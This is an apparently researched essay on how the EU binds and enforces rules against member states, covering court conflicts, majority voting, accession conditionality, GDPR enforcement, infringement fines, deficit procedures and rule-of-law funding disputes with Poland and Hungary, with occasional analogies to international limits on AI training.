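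Alter and Pavone disagree most sharply about how a judicial hierarchy affects lower-court judges. Alter argues that it gives them a reason to bypass higher national courts by referring questions to the European Court of Justice, while Pavone argues that it encourages them to keep quiet and wait for promotion. Both can be true of different judges. Pavone's evidence is stronger for the early decades, when references were rare and somebody had to explain to judges what a reference was. Rasmussen's archival research supports Pavone on the Netherlands, which Pavone's interviews did not cover, because it shows that members of the Dutch association for European law brought the first cases on Article 12.

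But a judge has to sign any reference a lawyer drafts. Pavone therefore explains why questions reached the European Court of Justice better than he explains why supreme courts eventually accepted its answers. He also differs from earlier scholars a little less than it first appears. A review in Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies notes that Alec Stone Sweet, a leading advocate of the judge-centred view, had already written that private parties had an interest in using European law. The evidence suggests that committed lawyers started the practice, some lower judges then found it useful, and governments tolerated it because it did them little harm until it had become too hard to reverse.

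### The argument over override threats

If Garrett and his colleagues were right, governments' views should have a measurable effect on the Court. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla tested this in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints* (2008), using rulings from 1987 to 1997. Any government may send the Court written observations on a pending case. The researchers split the cases into separate legal issues, recorded which side each government supported and gave more weight to governments with more votes in the Council. The more support a side had from governments, the more likely the Court was to rule for it, even after the researchers allowed for the Commission's position. They concluded that the judges feared that governments would override a ruling by changing the law and that the losing state would not comply.

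Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalysed the same data in 2012 and reached the opposite conclusion. Overriding an interpretation of the treaty requires all the governments to agree and every state to ratify the change. Even ordinary legislation needs a proposal from the Commission and usually a large majority. The governments that sent observations in a typical case fell far short of those thresholds, so Stone Sweet and Brunell argued that the threat of override was not credible. They also found that when governments did react against a ruling, the Court kept developing the law in much the same direction. Carrubba and his colleagues defended their results in a reply published alongside, arguing that a court might respond to the risk of override long before a majority had formed.

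The correlation between governments' observations and the Court's rulings is easier to accept than the claim that judges fear being overridden. Governments employ good lawyers, and their observations may win because they are persuasive or because they tell the judges about practical problems with a ruling. *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (2016), by Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin, separates these explanations from fear of override by comparing voting rules. A good argument should be equally persuasive under any voting rule, whereas a threat should have more influence when it is easier to carry out. In preliminary rulings from 1997 to 2008, governments' positions had more influence where a qualified majority could change the law than where unanimity was necessary. This is evidence that override threats have some effect, although cases under the two voting rules may differ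 in other ways, and the Court often rules against several governments at once.

### Where constitutional courts drew limits

Supreme courts can also threaten the Court of Justice, because it depends on national judges to apply its rulings. In his opinion in *Costa*, reproduced by Lexploria, Advocate General Maurice Lagrange warned that a conflict with the highest national courts could seriously damage the whole system.

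The first major conflict began with a German trading company that lost part of a deposit after failing to export all the maize meal its licence covered. The company argued that the Community's deposit rules violated its rights under the German constitution. In 1970 the Court of Justice upheld the rules and said that no national constitution could affect the validity of Community law. In May 1974 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also found nothing wrong with the deposit, but it disagreed about national constitutions. It said it would keep checking Community law against German fundamental rights as long as (in German, *solange*) the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights of its own.

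The Court of Justice developed its own protection of fundamental rights over the following years, and in 1977 the Community's political institutions issued a joint declaration promising to respect them. In October 1986 the German court reversed its position and said it would no longer review Community law as long as the Court of Justice generally provided equivalent protection. No German court had refused to apply a Community rule on these grounds in the meantime, so the threat seems to have improved Community law without making it much less uniform. But the Court of Justice had begun to recognise fundamental rights before 1974, so German pressure was probably not the only cause.

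On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court went further and held, by seven votes to one, that a Court of Justice ruling was not binding in Germany. A group of Germans had argued that the European Central Bank was exceeding its powers by buying government bonds, which it had done since 2015. The German judges referred the case to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018. They rejected that answer because they found it incomprehensible on a central point. They gave the European Central Bank three months to show that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects against its aims. Otherwise the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part.

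To resolve the crisis, the central bank released documents explaining its reasoning. The German parliament declared itself satisfied in July 2020, and the purchases continued. In April 2021 the constitutional court rejected requests to enforce its ruling further. The European Commission opened an infringement procedure that June and closed it in December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and promised to do all it could to prevent a repetition. It is unclear what the government could do, since it cannot tell the constitutional court how to rule.

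Poland's Constitutional Tribunal sided with the government in its conflict with the EU over changes to the judiciary. On 7 October 2021, in a case brought by Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki, it held that parts of the EU treaties, as interpreted by the Court of Justice, were incompatible with the Polish constitution. It also held that Polish courts could not use EU law to examine whether judges had been properly appointed. That July, it had already rejected the Court's temporary orders on the organisation of Polish courts. The tribunal challenged the Court's authority to protect judicial independence at all, whereas the German judges had objected to one programme and left the central bank a way to satisfy them.

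The Commission sued, and on 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice found against Poland on every point. It held that a state cannot rely on its constitutional identity to escape values it accepted on joining, such as the rule of law (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). National courts that think the EU has exceeded its powers may raise this only through a preliminary reference. Wahl reads this as a rule for constitutional courts in general, so it also covers what the German judges did in 2020 (*ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, 2026).

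The Court also held that the Polish Tribunal was not an independent court, partly because three of its judges had taken seats to which an earlier parliament had already elected other people. A former prime minister from Law and Justice, the party that had appointed them, called the judgment a "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). By then Law and Justice had lost power, and the new government had stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings in the official journal. Its justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, called the Court of Justice "also a Polish court" and said the state now had to reform the Tribunal, according to Polskie Radio's *EU court ruling reignites row over Poland’s Constitutional Tribunal* (2025). The Court of Justice cannot annul a Polish judgment or remove a Polish judge, so the reform depends on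 Polish politicians. Until then, ordinary Polish judges have to decide case by case whether to follow their constitutional court or the Court of Justice.

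## The single market: majority voting and conditions of access

Direct effect and primacy bound governments to rules they had mostly agreed to. Majority voting goes further because it can bind a government to a rule it voted against. The 1957 treaty provided for majority voting, but governments did not accept it for most laws on the common market until a second treaty almost thirty years later.

### The empty chair

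The European Economic Community introduced majority voting in stages, with the largest due on 1 January 1966. From then on, the Council could decide by majority on grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, a proposal would need 12 votes out of 17. France, West Germany and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. France therefore could not block a proposal without the support of at least one state other than Luxembourg.

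The crisis began with a dispute over farm funding. In March 1965 the Commission, under its German president Walter Hallstein, offered France the long-term farm funding it wanted. In return, import duties would go into the Community's own budget, and the parliamentary assembly would get a say in spending them. De Gaulle wanted the funding but refused the rest. Talks collapsed in the early hours of 1 July, and France stopped attending the Council.

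Judging by the evidence in van Middelaar's *Spanning the River* (2008), the farm dispute was largely a pretext. De Gaulle wanted to stop majority voting. Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, later revealed that a month before the clash, he and de Gaulle had discussed how to profit from it.

The boycott went badly for de Gaulle. The other five governments kept meeting as the Council and secretly promised each other not to change the treaty. At home, a farmers' federation with five million members, worried about its subsidies, called for a vote against him in the December presidential election. He won only 44% of the vote in the first round, and although he won the runoff, France agreed to talk.

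The resulting Luxembourg Compromise of 29 January 1966 is four short paragraphs long. Under it, when a vote touches a state's very important interests, ministers will try "within a reasonable time" to find a solution that everyone can accept. France added that the discussion must then continue until all agree. The other five did not accept this, so the text records the disagreement and provides for work to resume. In 1982 a British minister told Parliament that the compromise was "not a legal document" (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 June 1982 vol 25 c272W*).

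It worked as a veto anyway, because the five had no good way to enforce a vote against France. Robert Marjolin, a French member of the Commission, thought that outvoting France, then suing it in the Court of Justice when it ignored the decision, would have destroyed the Community. Couve de Murville made a similar point about West Germany, asking who would face the farmers' revolt if the others set its grain price against its will.

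### How much the veto held up

The compromise is usually said to have paralysed the Community for nearly two decades. CVCE writes that governments came to use it as a veto even on minor issues. States formally invoked it perhaps ten times in fifteen years, but according to van Middelaar, one objection was enough to stall a discussion, and hundreds of Commission proposals never became law. He cites a Belgian diplomat's estimate that the Council voted six to ten times between 1966 and 1974, about 35 times in the next five years and about 90 times between 1980 and 1984.

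Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, doubt much of this. They point out that estimates of how often ministers voted contradict each other, and that the number of votes is the wrong measure because a minister who knows the others can outvote him may give way before anyone calls a vote. They tested whether anything changed after December 1974, when heads of government promised to stop requiring unanimity on every question, and found no significant effect. Their explanation is that the formal voting rules had been working more or less as written all along, whereas other scholars would say that the veto survived.

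The objection to counting votes is convincing. But a veto reserved for very important interests would matter most in a few cases, which an average over many ordinary proposals could miss.

The veto also had limits. In May 1982 the United Kingdom tried to block annual farm prices it had already accepted, to win concessions on the Community budget. The Belgian chairman held the vote anyway. Only Denmark and Greece supported the British, and France, which had invented the veto, sided with the majority. The French agriculture minister said the compromise had never been meant to let one state paralyse the Community.

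### The Single European Act

In June 1985 the Commission published a White Paper listing about 300 measures to remove the remaining barriers to trade by the end of 1992. They covered matters such as product standards, border checks and public purchasing, and few had a realistic chance of being adopted if a single government could veto them.

The Single European Act, a treaty that the member states signed in February 1986, added Article 100a, which let the Council pass most single-market laws by qualified majority. Taxation, the free movement of people and employees' rights still required unanimity. A government that lost a vote could ask to keep a stricter national rule, for example to protect the environment, and the Commission would check that the rule was not disguised protectionism. The treaty came into force on 1 July 1987.

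All twelve governments had to agree to give up unanimity. *Negotiating the Single European Act* (Moravcsik, 1991) explains the treaty as a bargain among the United Kingdom, France and West Germany. In 1983 the French government abandoned its attempt to spend its way out of recession. All three governments then wanted more open markets, which made the bargain possible. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted the single market but disliked treaty change. France and West Germany could put pressure on her by threatening to go ahead without Britain in a "two-track" Europe.

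In *1992: Recasting the European Bargain* (1989), the political scientists Sandholtz and Zysman gave more credit to the Commission and to big companies. In their account, American decline and the rise of Japan made European leaders rethink their interests after national economic strategies had failed. The Commission then supplied a programme, which a coalition of multinational companies supported. Wisse Dekker, head of the Dutch electronics company Philips, had published his own plan for a single market in January 1985, five months before the White Paper. *Market Making as Crisis Management*, Ballor's later history of the White Paper, finds that disagreement among officials left the programme open to outsized influence from those with a stake in the outcome.

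In both accounts, the French change of policy mattered. They differ mainly on who turned a shared interest into a treaty. The influence of business and the Commission can explain what the White Paper contained, but it is less good at explaining the exceptions for tax and employees' rights, which look like the work of governments protecting themselves. It seems that companies helped to make the market attractive, and governments then accepted majority voting as the only practical way of getting it.

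Golub's *In the shadow of the vote?* notes that nearly all accounts credit the Single European Act with ending a long period of stagnation. If formal voting rules already mattered before 1987, the Act's main effect was to extend majority voting to many more subjects, and there was less of a veto culture to abolish.

### Who can block a law today

The treaties no longer give each state a fixed number of votes. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* says that about 80% of EU laws pass by a rule with two conditions: at least 55% of the states must be in favour (15 of 27), and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. If fewer than four states vote against, the population condition drops away. With $y$ states in favour, representing a share $p$ of the population, a law passes when

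$$y \ge 15 \quad \text{and} \quad (p \ge 65\% \ \text{ or } \ y \ge 24)$$

An abstention counts as a vote against. The 2026 population figures come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), which gives Germany 18.47% of the EU's population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%. The table uses these figures to show whether a law would pass if different groups of states opposed it and all the others supported it.

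| States voting against | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 46.84% | Law passes |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 46.97% | Law fails |
| Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia | 14.03% | Law passes |
| The 12 smallest states | 8.15% | Law passes |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.57% | Law fails |

Germany, France and Italy together hold far more than the 35% of the population needed to block a law, but they cannot block one without a fourth state. Any fourth state is enough, even Malta, with 0.13% of the population. Thirteen small states with less than a tenth of the population can also block a law, even if all the large states want it.

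Ministers pass most laws without any state voting against, although negotiators keep count of who might block. A group too small to block can still ask for more discussion. According to CVCE, since April 2017 such a group has needed only 55% of the population, or of the number of states, required to block. The Council must then look for a satisfactory solution "within a reasonable time", the phrase ministers used in Luxembourg in 1966. Each government still has a veto on matters that governments regard as sensitive, such as tax and foreign policy.

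States that lose a vote do not always comply. In September 2015 interior ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, over the opposition of Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. Hungary accepted nobody and Czechia accepted twelve people. Poland had voted for the scheme but took no one after a change of government. The Court of Justice found all three in breach in April 2020, more than two years after the scheme had ended. *Not dead yet* (Reestman and Beukers, 2017) argues that the EU has never been able to impose a majority decision on a state whose fundamental interests are at stake. That is a little too strong, since states carry out many laws they voted against, but it describes the asylum scheme well. A state that voted against a limit on training AI models, believing that its security depended on such models, would probably behave more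 like Hungary than like a government outvoted on product labels.

### Why being outvoted on regulation was tolerable

Part of the answer is that governments had fewer things to vote on. In the 1970s the German retailer Rewe tried to import cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol. German law required at least 25% for such drinks. The government defended the rule partly on health grounds, arguing that weak spirits make people tolerant of alcohol more easily than strong ones do. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in February 1979 and held that a drink lawfully made and sold in one member state should normally be allowed into the others. A state could refuse only for a sufficiently important reason, such as public health or consumer protection, and in this case a label stating the strength would have been enough.

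The Commission turned the judgment into a general policy of mutual recognition. Previously, ministers usually opened a market by agreeing on one detailed European standard for each product, which could take more than a decade. Under the new policy, each state could keep its rules for its own producers as long as it admitted goods made under other states' rules. The White Paper relied on mutual recognition where national rules had similar aims. Where they did not, the Council would pass a law containing only the essential safety requirements, and technical bodies would write the details. The political scientists Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier argued in 1994 that the judgment mattered mostly because the Commission used it this way, and because firms and governments then argued about the policy. The judges had left states considerable room to refuse imports.

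Mutual recognition works when a low standard mainly affects the people who choose to buy the product. A German who distrusted weak liqueur could decline to buy it, but a state could not protect itself that way from a dangerous AI model that a neighbour had allowed a company to train.

Regulation also cost the EU little. Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, pointed out in the 1990s that the EU's budget, around 1% of its members' income, leaves it little room to govern by spending. Firms pay most of the cost of complying with regulation, so the Commission could propose far more rules than it could have funded as programmes, and finance ministers had little reason to object.

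This is true of a rule on toy safety or car exhausts, but less true when governments carry out the regulated activity themselves. A 1991 sewage directive required towns across the EU to build expensive treatment plants, and some states were still failing to comply decades later. Firms also complain to their governments, so costs to an industry become a political problem when the industry is large and concentrated in one country, as frontier AI development is.

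Finally, governments that disliked one law could get something in exchange. Van Middelaar compares the Council's package deals, in which ministers traded farm prices, money and official posts, with the old peace conferences at which monarchs traded territory. As part of the single market deal, the governments agreed in 1988 to double the funds for poorer regions by 1993, which helped Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain accept competition from stronger economies.

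Exemptions did the same for individual laws. The Working Time Directive of 1993 limited the average working week to 48 hours, but the United Kingdom had secured a clause allowing states to let workers agree to longer hours. It still abstained, and then sued because the Council had treated the law as a health and safety measure, which needed only a majority. It lost almost entirely in 1996, but the exemption survived and British employers used it widely. Such deals make the law less uniform. This was tolerable for working hours, but a limit on AI training would have little effect if it exempted the state with the most capable developers.

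### Joining the club, or only the market

Member states vote on each new law, but a country that applies to join has to accept all the laws already passed, some 80,000 pages by the 2004 enlargement. It can negotiate over when they take effect but has little say over their content. In 1993 the member states also made democracy and a working market economy conditions of entry. Every existing member has to ratify an accession treaty, so any one of them can keep an applicant out.

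Ten countries, eight of them formerly communist, accepted these terms and joined on 1 May 2004. In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier asked why the candidates in Central and Eastern Europe had adopted EU rules. Their explanation treats it as a calculation, which in simplified form is

$$(p_c - p_n)\,R > C$$

Here $R$ is the value of the reward, $C$ is the domestic cost of adopting the rules, $p_c$ is the chance of getting the reward after complying, and $p_n$ is the chance of getting it without complying. However much a government wants to join, it has little reason to adopt the rules if it does not believe the promise of the reward, which makes $p_c$ small, or the threat to withhold it, which makes $p_n$ large.

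A comparison of countries and policy areas over time found that governments adopted EU rules selectively in the early 1990s, when membership was a vague prospect. Once the EU had made a credible offer of membership and opened negotiations, they adopted rules quickly and broadly, including in areas where officials had shown no sign of being persuaded that the rules were good. Persuasion and imitation explained some earlier cases but not the general pattern.

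Slovakia shows how a credible threat to withhold EU membership could help change a government. In 1997 the EU left the country out of the first round of accession talks because of the authoritarian habits of its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar. He did not reform, but his opponents won the 1998 election partly by promising to get Slovakia back on track for membership, and it joined alongside the first-round countries in 2004. Where a leader would have lost power by cooperating, the offer of membership worked only through the voters, if it worked at all.

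Türkiye is the reverse case. It abolished the death penalty and passed other large reforms while membership looked possible. Membership talks opened in 2005 but soon stalled over Cyprus, several European leaders said openly that they did not want Türkiye to join, and the reforms slowed. Turkish politics changed in other ways at the same time, so this is only suggestive evidence that the reforms slowed because membership looked less likely.

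New member governments mostly kept complying with ordinary EU law after joining, even though the reward of membership was no longer at stake. Sedelmeier found in 2008 that in their first four years the new members had a better compliance record than almost all the old ones. The same did not hold for democratic standards, as the later conflicts with Hungary and Poland showed.

Norwegians voted against joining the European Communities in 1972 and the EU in 1994, but Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In return, these states adopt new single-market laws as the EU passes them. Their experts can advise the Commission on drafts, but the states have no vote in the Council or the European Parliament. An official Norwegian inquiry estimated in 2012 that the country had adopted about three-quarters of EU law.

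Norway can formally refuse an EU law. If it does, the EU can suspend the related part of their agreement, which would hurt Norwegian companies uninvolved in the dispute. In 2011 the Norwegian government said it would refuse a directive opening postal services to competition. A new government dropped the objection in 2013, before it was clear how the EU would respond. Norway, a rich and stable democracy, thus applies laws it has no vote on because it values access to the market more than having a vote. Foreign companies face the same pressure as neighbouring states.

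### Data protection

By the 1980s some European countries had strict laws on personal data and others had none, which threatened trade between them. In 1989 the French regulator stopped Fiat's French subsidiary from sending staff records to Italy, which had no such law, until the Italian parent company signed a contract to protect them. The political scientist Abraham Newman has argued that national regulators blocked data transfers to force a reluctant Commission to propose a European law.

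The result was a 1995 directive, which the Council could pass by majority because it concerned the single market. It gave people rights over their data and required states to set up independent regulators. In return, states could no longer block data transfers to other member states on privacy grounds. Data could normally leave the EU only for countries with adequate protection. Governments had until October 1998 to write the rules into national law. In January 2000 the Commission decided to sue five that had not, including France and Germany, and France did not finish until 2004.

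Differences between the national laws persisted, and in 2016 the EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Austria voted against it, complaining that it was in some respects weaker than Austrian law, but has had to apply it since 25 May 2018, like every other member state. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

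The weak point was who would impose the fines. Companies did not want to answer to 27 regulators, so the regulation gives each company that operates across borders a lead authority, in the country where it has its main European base. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other regulators have four weeks to object. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides by a two-thirds majority, and its decision binds the lead authority. The other regulators can therefore outvote the lead authority, much as governments can outvote one another, but only after it has produced a draft.

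Ireland's regulator is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook was making users accept personalised advertising as a condition of using the service. The Irish regulator sent its draft decision to the other regulators in October 2021, more than three years later. It accepted Facebook's main legal argument and proposed a fine of at most €36 million for poor explanations to users. The other regulators objected, and in December 2022 the board rejected the legal argument. Facebook's final fine was €210 million, imposed four and a half years after the complaint.

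Ireland gains jobs and tax revenue from these companies, which gives it an obvious motive to be lenient, though that does not prove it has been. The Irish regulator has said that large cases are complicated and that companies contest every step, and it has issued several of the biggest fines under the regulation. But the largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, came only after the board overruled the Irish draft decision, which had proposed no fine.

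Norway's regulator avoided the delay by using the GDPR's emergency procedure, which lets any national authority in the European Economic Area act on its own territory for up to three months. In July 2023 it banned Meta from personalising adverts on the legal grounds Meta was then relying on. It then asked the board to extend the ban, and that October the board told Ireland to apply it across the whole area. Norway had no vote in the board and had had none on the regulation.

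In late 2025 the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, normally 12 to 15 months, which take effect in April 2027. They leave the lead authority in place. In newer laws the EU has instead made the Commission responsible for supervising the largest online platforms and, under the AI Act, the providers of general-purpose AI models.

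## Fines, deficit rules and frozen funds: enforcing EU law against governments

When a government breaks EU law, the Commission can bring an infringement procedure against it, and the Court of Justice can eventually order the state to pay a penalty. The EU can also fine euro countries that borrow too much, though it has never done so. It can withhold funds from states that undermine their own courts, as it has done with Poland and Hungary.

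### From a letter to a daily penalty

The Commission starts with a letter of formal notice asking the government to explain itself, usually within two months. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which is a formal request to comply, usually within another two months. It can then refer the case to the Court of Justice, according to the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*. If the Court finds a breach, the state must end it but normally pays nothing yet.

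The Court usually fines a government only in a second case. If the government ignores the first judgment, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty that runs until the state complies, or both. The Court first used this power in 2000, when it ordered Greece to pay €20,000 a day over a rubbish dump in Crete. But if a government does not report the laws it has passed to carry out a directive, the Commission can ask for a fine in the first case.

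The Commission calculates the daily penalty it proposes as

$$P = F \times s \times d \times n$$

Here $F$ is a standard amount, $s$ rises from 1 to 20 with the seriousness of the breach, $d$ from 1 to 3 with its duration, and $n$ with the size of the state's economy and population. The judges decide the final sum. They can exceed the proposal if the state has ignored an earlier judgment, but not on the faster route for directives.

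In 2025, the European Commission opened 552 infringement procedures and closed 554 cases. It referred 71 cases to the Court of Justice and asked for fines in 20 of them (Bonini, 2026). According to the Commission, governments settle about two-thirds of cases after the first letter and about 95% before any referral to the Court.

These percentages make the procedure look more effective than it is. Almost 70% of the new cases in 2025 concerned directives that governments were late in writing into national law, and many of those governments probably meant to do so eventually. The cases the Commission closed that year had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five. In April 2026, the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* criticised the Commission for being reluctant to go to Court even over clear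 and persistent breaches. That month, the Commission promised to move faster and propose higher fines.

### Why no government has paid a deficit fine

Countries that share a currency have reason to worry about each other's debts. The EU treaties therefore limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP and its total debt to 60%. At Germany's insistence, the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and a schedule of fines for euro countries.

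National ministers in the Council decide whether a state's deficit is excessive, how the state should correct it and whether to punish a failure to act. The Commission can only make recommendations to the Council, and the treaty does not allow it to bring an ordinary infringement case over an excessive deficit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Compliance and enforcement* describes the finding of a breach as a political decision.

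France and Germany both broke the 3% deficit limit in 2002 and 2003. The Commission recommended giving them formal notice, the last step before sanctions, but on 25 November 2003 the recommendation failed to win enough votes in the Council. Ministers instead suspended both procedures and asked the two governments to correct their deficits by 2005. Each government could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* points out that ministers are not neutral, because their own countries may face the procedure later.

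The Commission sued the Council and won in part (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). The judges would not review the ministers' failure to adopt the recommendations, since a vote that falls short of a majority produces no decision to annul. But they annulled the suspension because the Council could not invent a procedure that the treaty did not contain, or change its earlier recommendations without a new recommendation from the Commission.

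The ruling made little difference to France and Germany. Daniel Gros, who ran a Brussels think tank, told Voice of America that the Council still had the last word on fines. *Commission go-slow over budget deficits* (King, 2004) reports that the day after the ruling, the Commission put off any new recommendation until the autumn. In December it decided that neither country needed further action. EU governments loosened the pact in 2005, allowing longer deadlines and more reasons for missing them.

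After the Greek debt crisis, the EU tried to stop ministers from protecting each other from fines. The European Parliament's *The EU framework for fiscal policies* dates the package of laws, called the Six-Pack, to December 2011. The Six-Pack reversed the vote on fines, so a fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it.

In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough about their deficits. Each faced a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, more than €2 billion in Spain's case. On 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economy and both countries' earlier reforms, and the ministers accepted this. No country had ever paid a deficit fine (auf dem Brinke, 2016, *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*). The new voting rule had given the Commission more power over fines, but the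 Commission was no more willing to use it than ministers had been. In May its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said that France kept getting leniency "because it is France".

No state has paid a deficit fine since. The Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* lists ten open procedures as of July 2026, including those against France, Italy and Poland, and mentions no fines. A 2024 reform cut the fine to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, partly to make it easier to impose. For Italy, the maximum would still exceed a billion euros each time, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

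The excessive deficit procedure against Romania has been open since 2020. In June 2025 the Council found that Romania had not taken effective action, and a month later it gave the country until 2030 to correct its deficit. The deficit was 7.9% of GDP in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Bulgaria the latest addition to the EU's Excessive Deficit Club*. The Council cannot fine Romania for its deficit because Romania does not use the euro.

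The procedure may still have some effect. Spain brought its deficit under 3% and left the procedure in 2019, although economic growth and low interest rates probably did more than pressure from Brussels. The EU has also fined Spain (about €19 million in 2015) and Austria (about €27 million in 2018) for false deficit figures, in both cases over regional accounts. Lying about a deficit is easier to punish than running one, because few ministers expect to face the same charge, and a fine for the deficit itself takes money from a government that is already short of it. If the states that host frontier AI developers had to vote on penalties for one another, they would have the same motive for leniency as the finance ministers of 2003.

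### Article 7 and the search for a majority

In Hungary after 2010 and Poland after 2015, governing parties gained control over institutions meant to check them, including courts. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, written for such cases, lets the EU suspend a state's voting rights for serious and persistent breaches of the EU's basic values. But the leaders of all the other member states must first agree that such a breach exists.

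The Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other, which made suspension impossible. The Council held hearings on both but never even voted on the preliminary finding of a risk, which needs the support of only four-fifths of the states.

In 2020, while negotiating a seven-year budget and a large pandemic recovery fund, the EU prepared a regulation that would let a qualified majority of the Council suspend payments to member states. Poland and Hungary did not have the votes to stop the regulation, so they blocked the budget, which needed unanimity. They gave way that December after the Commission agreed not to use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The Court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission opened a case against Hungary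 in April, after Viktor Orbán won re-election.

The regulation is narrower than Article 7 because the Commission has to show that breaches of the rule of law harm the EU's finances, or seriously risk doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. This requirement fit the Hungarian case, where the Commission suspected corruption in public contracts. The EU put pressure on Poland through daily penalties and the conditions of the recovery fund, and has never used the regulation against it.

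### Poland's fines

In November 2017 the Court threatened Poland with a fine of at least €100,000 a day if it went on logging in the protected Białowieża Forest. Poland withdrew its machines and never had to pay. In September 2021 the Court fined Poland €500,000 a day for ignoring an order to stop mining at Turów, an open-cast coal mine near the Czech border. But this time Poland kept the mine open, and it settled with Czechia the following February.

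The largest penalty concerned a chamber of the Polish supreme court with the power to discipline judges for their rulings. In July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work while the case was pending, and in October it fined Poland €1 million a day for not obeying. These penalties enforced temporary orders, so the Commission did not have to win two full cases first.

Poland replaced the chamber in July 2022. The Court halved the penalty in April 2023 and ended it with the final judgment that June. By then it had cost Poland about €556 million. The fine probably contributed to the change, but Poland also stood to gain about €35 billion from the recovery fund if it carried out this and other judicial reforms. Critics objected that the new chamber included judges whose appointments were in dispute.

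The governing party, Law and Justice, lost its majority in October 2023. The following February the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, and in May it ended the Article 7 procedure. Donald Tusk's new government had presented a reform plan but had not yet passed most of the laws, partly because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, could veto them. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded Duda in August 2025, was also backed by Law and Justice, and in late 2026 the government still lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override his vetoes. Poland regained access to the EU funds well before it had repaired its courts, as the Court of Justice's December 2025 judgment on the Constitutional Tribunal showed.

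### Hungary before and after Orbán

In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds, EU money for poorer regions. The Commission withheld more under separate conditions on judicial independence and fundamental rights, and Hungary's recovery money also depended on reforms. A year later the Commission decided that Hungary had reformed its courts enough to regain about €10 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026) puts this at $12.1 billion.

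The timing looked suspicious because the Commission released the money the day before a summit at which Orbán left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied making a deal, and the European Parliament sued it over the decision. A similar report appeared in September 2025, about releasing €550 million in return for Orbán's support for sanctions on Russia. The Commission denied that too, according to Investor.bg's *Ще изплати ли ЕК 545 млн. евро от замразените пари за Унгария?*.

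The European Commission then paid only €163.5 million of the €545 million that Hungary had requested, while most of an €18 billion total stayed frozen, according to LB.ua's *Єврокомісія частково відмовила Угорщині у розблокуванні €545 млн* (2025). That makes it less likely that the Commission simply traded money for votes. But Orbán's vetoes on foreign policy gave the other governments a reason to bargain with him.

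Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 with enough seats to change the constitution. On 29 May, Magyar agreed a plan with the Commission to release €16.4 billion in EU funds. Under the plan, Hungary would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and phase out the trusts through which Orbán's government had placed public assets under private boards (Pala, 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*).

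Hungary's parliament amended more than 100 laws to meet the conditions, according to Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария*. The table shows the status of the funds in late 2026.

| Money | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion funds suspended under the 2020 regulation | €6.3 billion | The Commission proposed releasing €4.2 billion in September |
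| Recovery fund | €10 billion | The Commission backed paying nearly all of it in November; other governments still had to approve |
| Other cohesion funds | About €2 billion | Still blocked over asylum, academic freedom and a child-protection law that restricts gay and transgender rights |

Hungary had already lost most of the €2.1 billion missing from the first row, because suspended funds expire if the state does not regain them in time. The Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for the recovery money. According to HotNews.ro's *Fondurile PNRR integrale ale Ungariei, de 10.000.000.000 de euro, deblocate*, the remaining condition was a report on how well Hungary's tax rules worked, and the country had two months to finish it.

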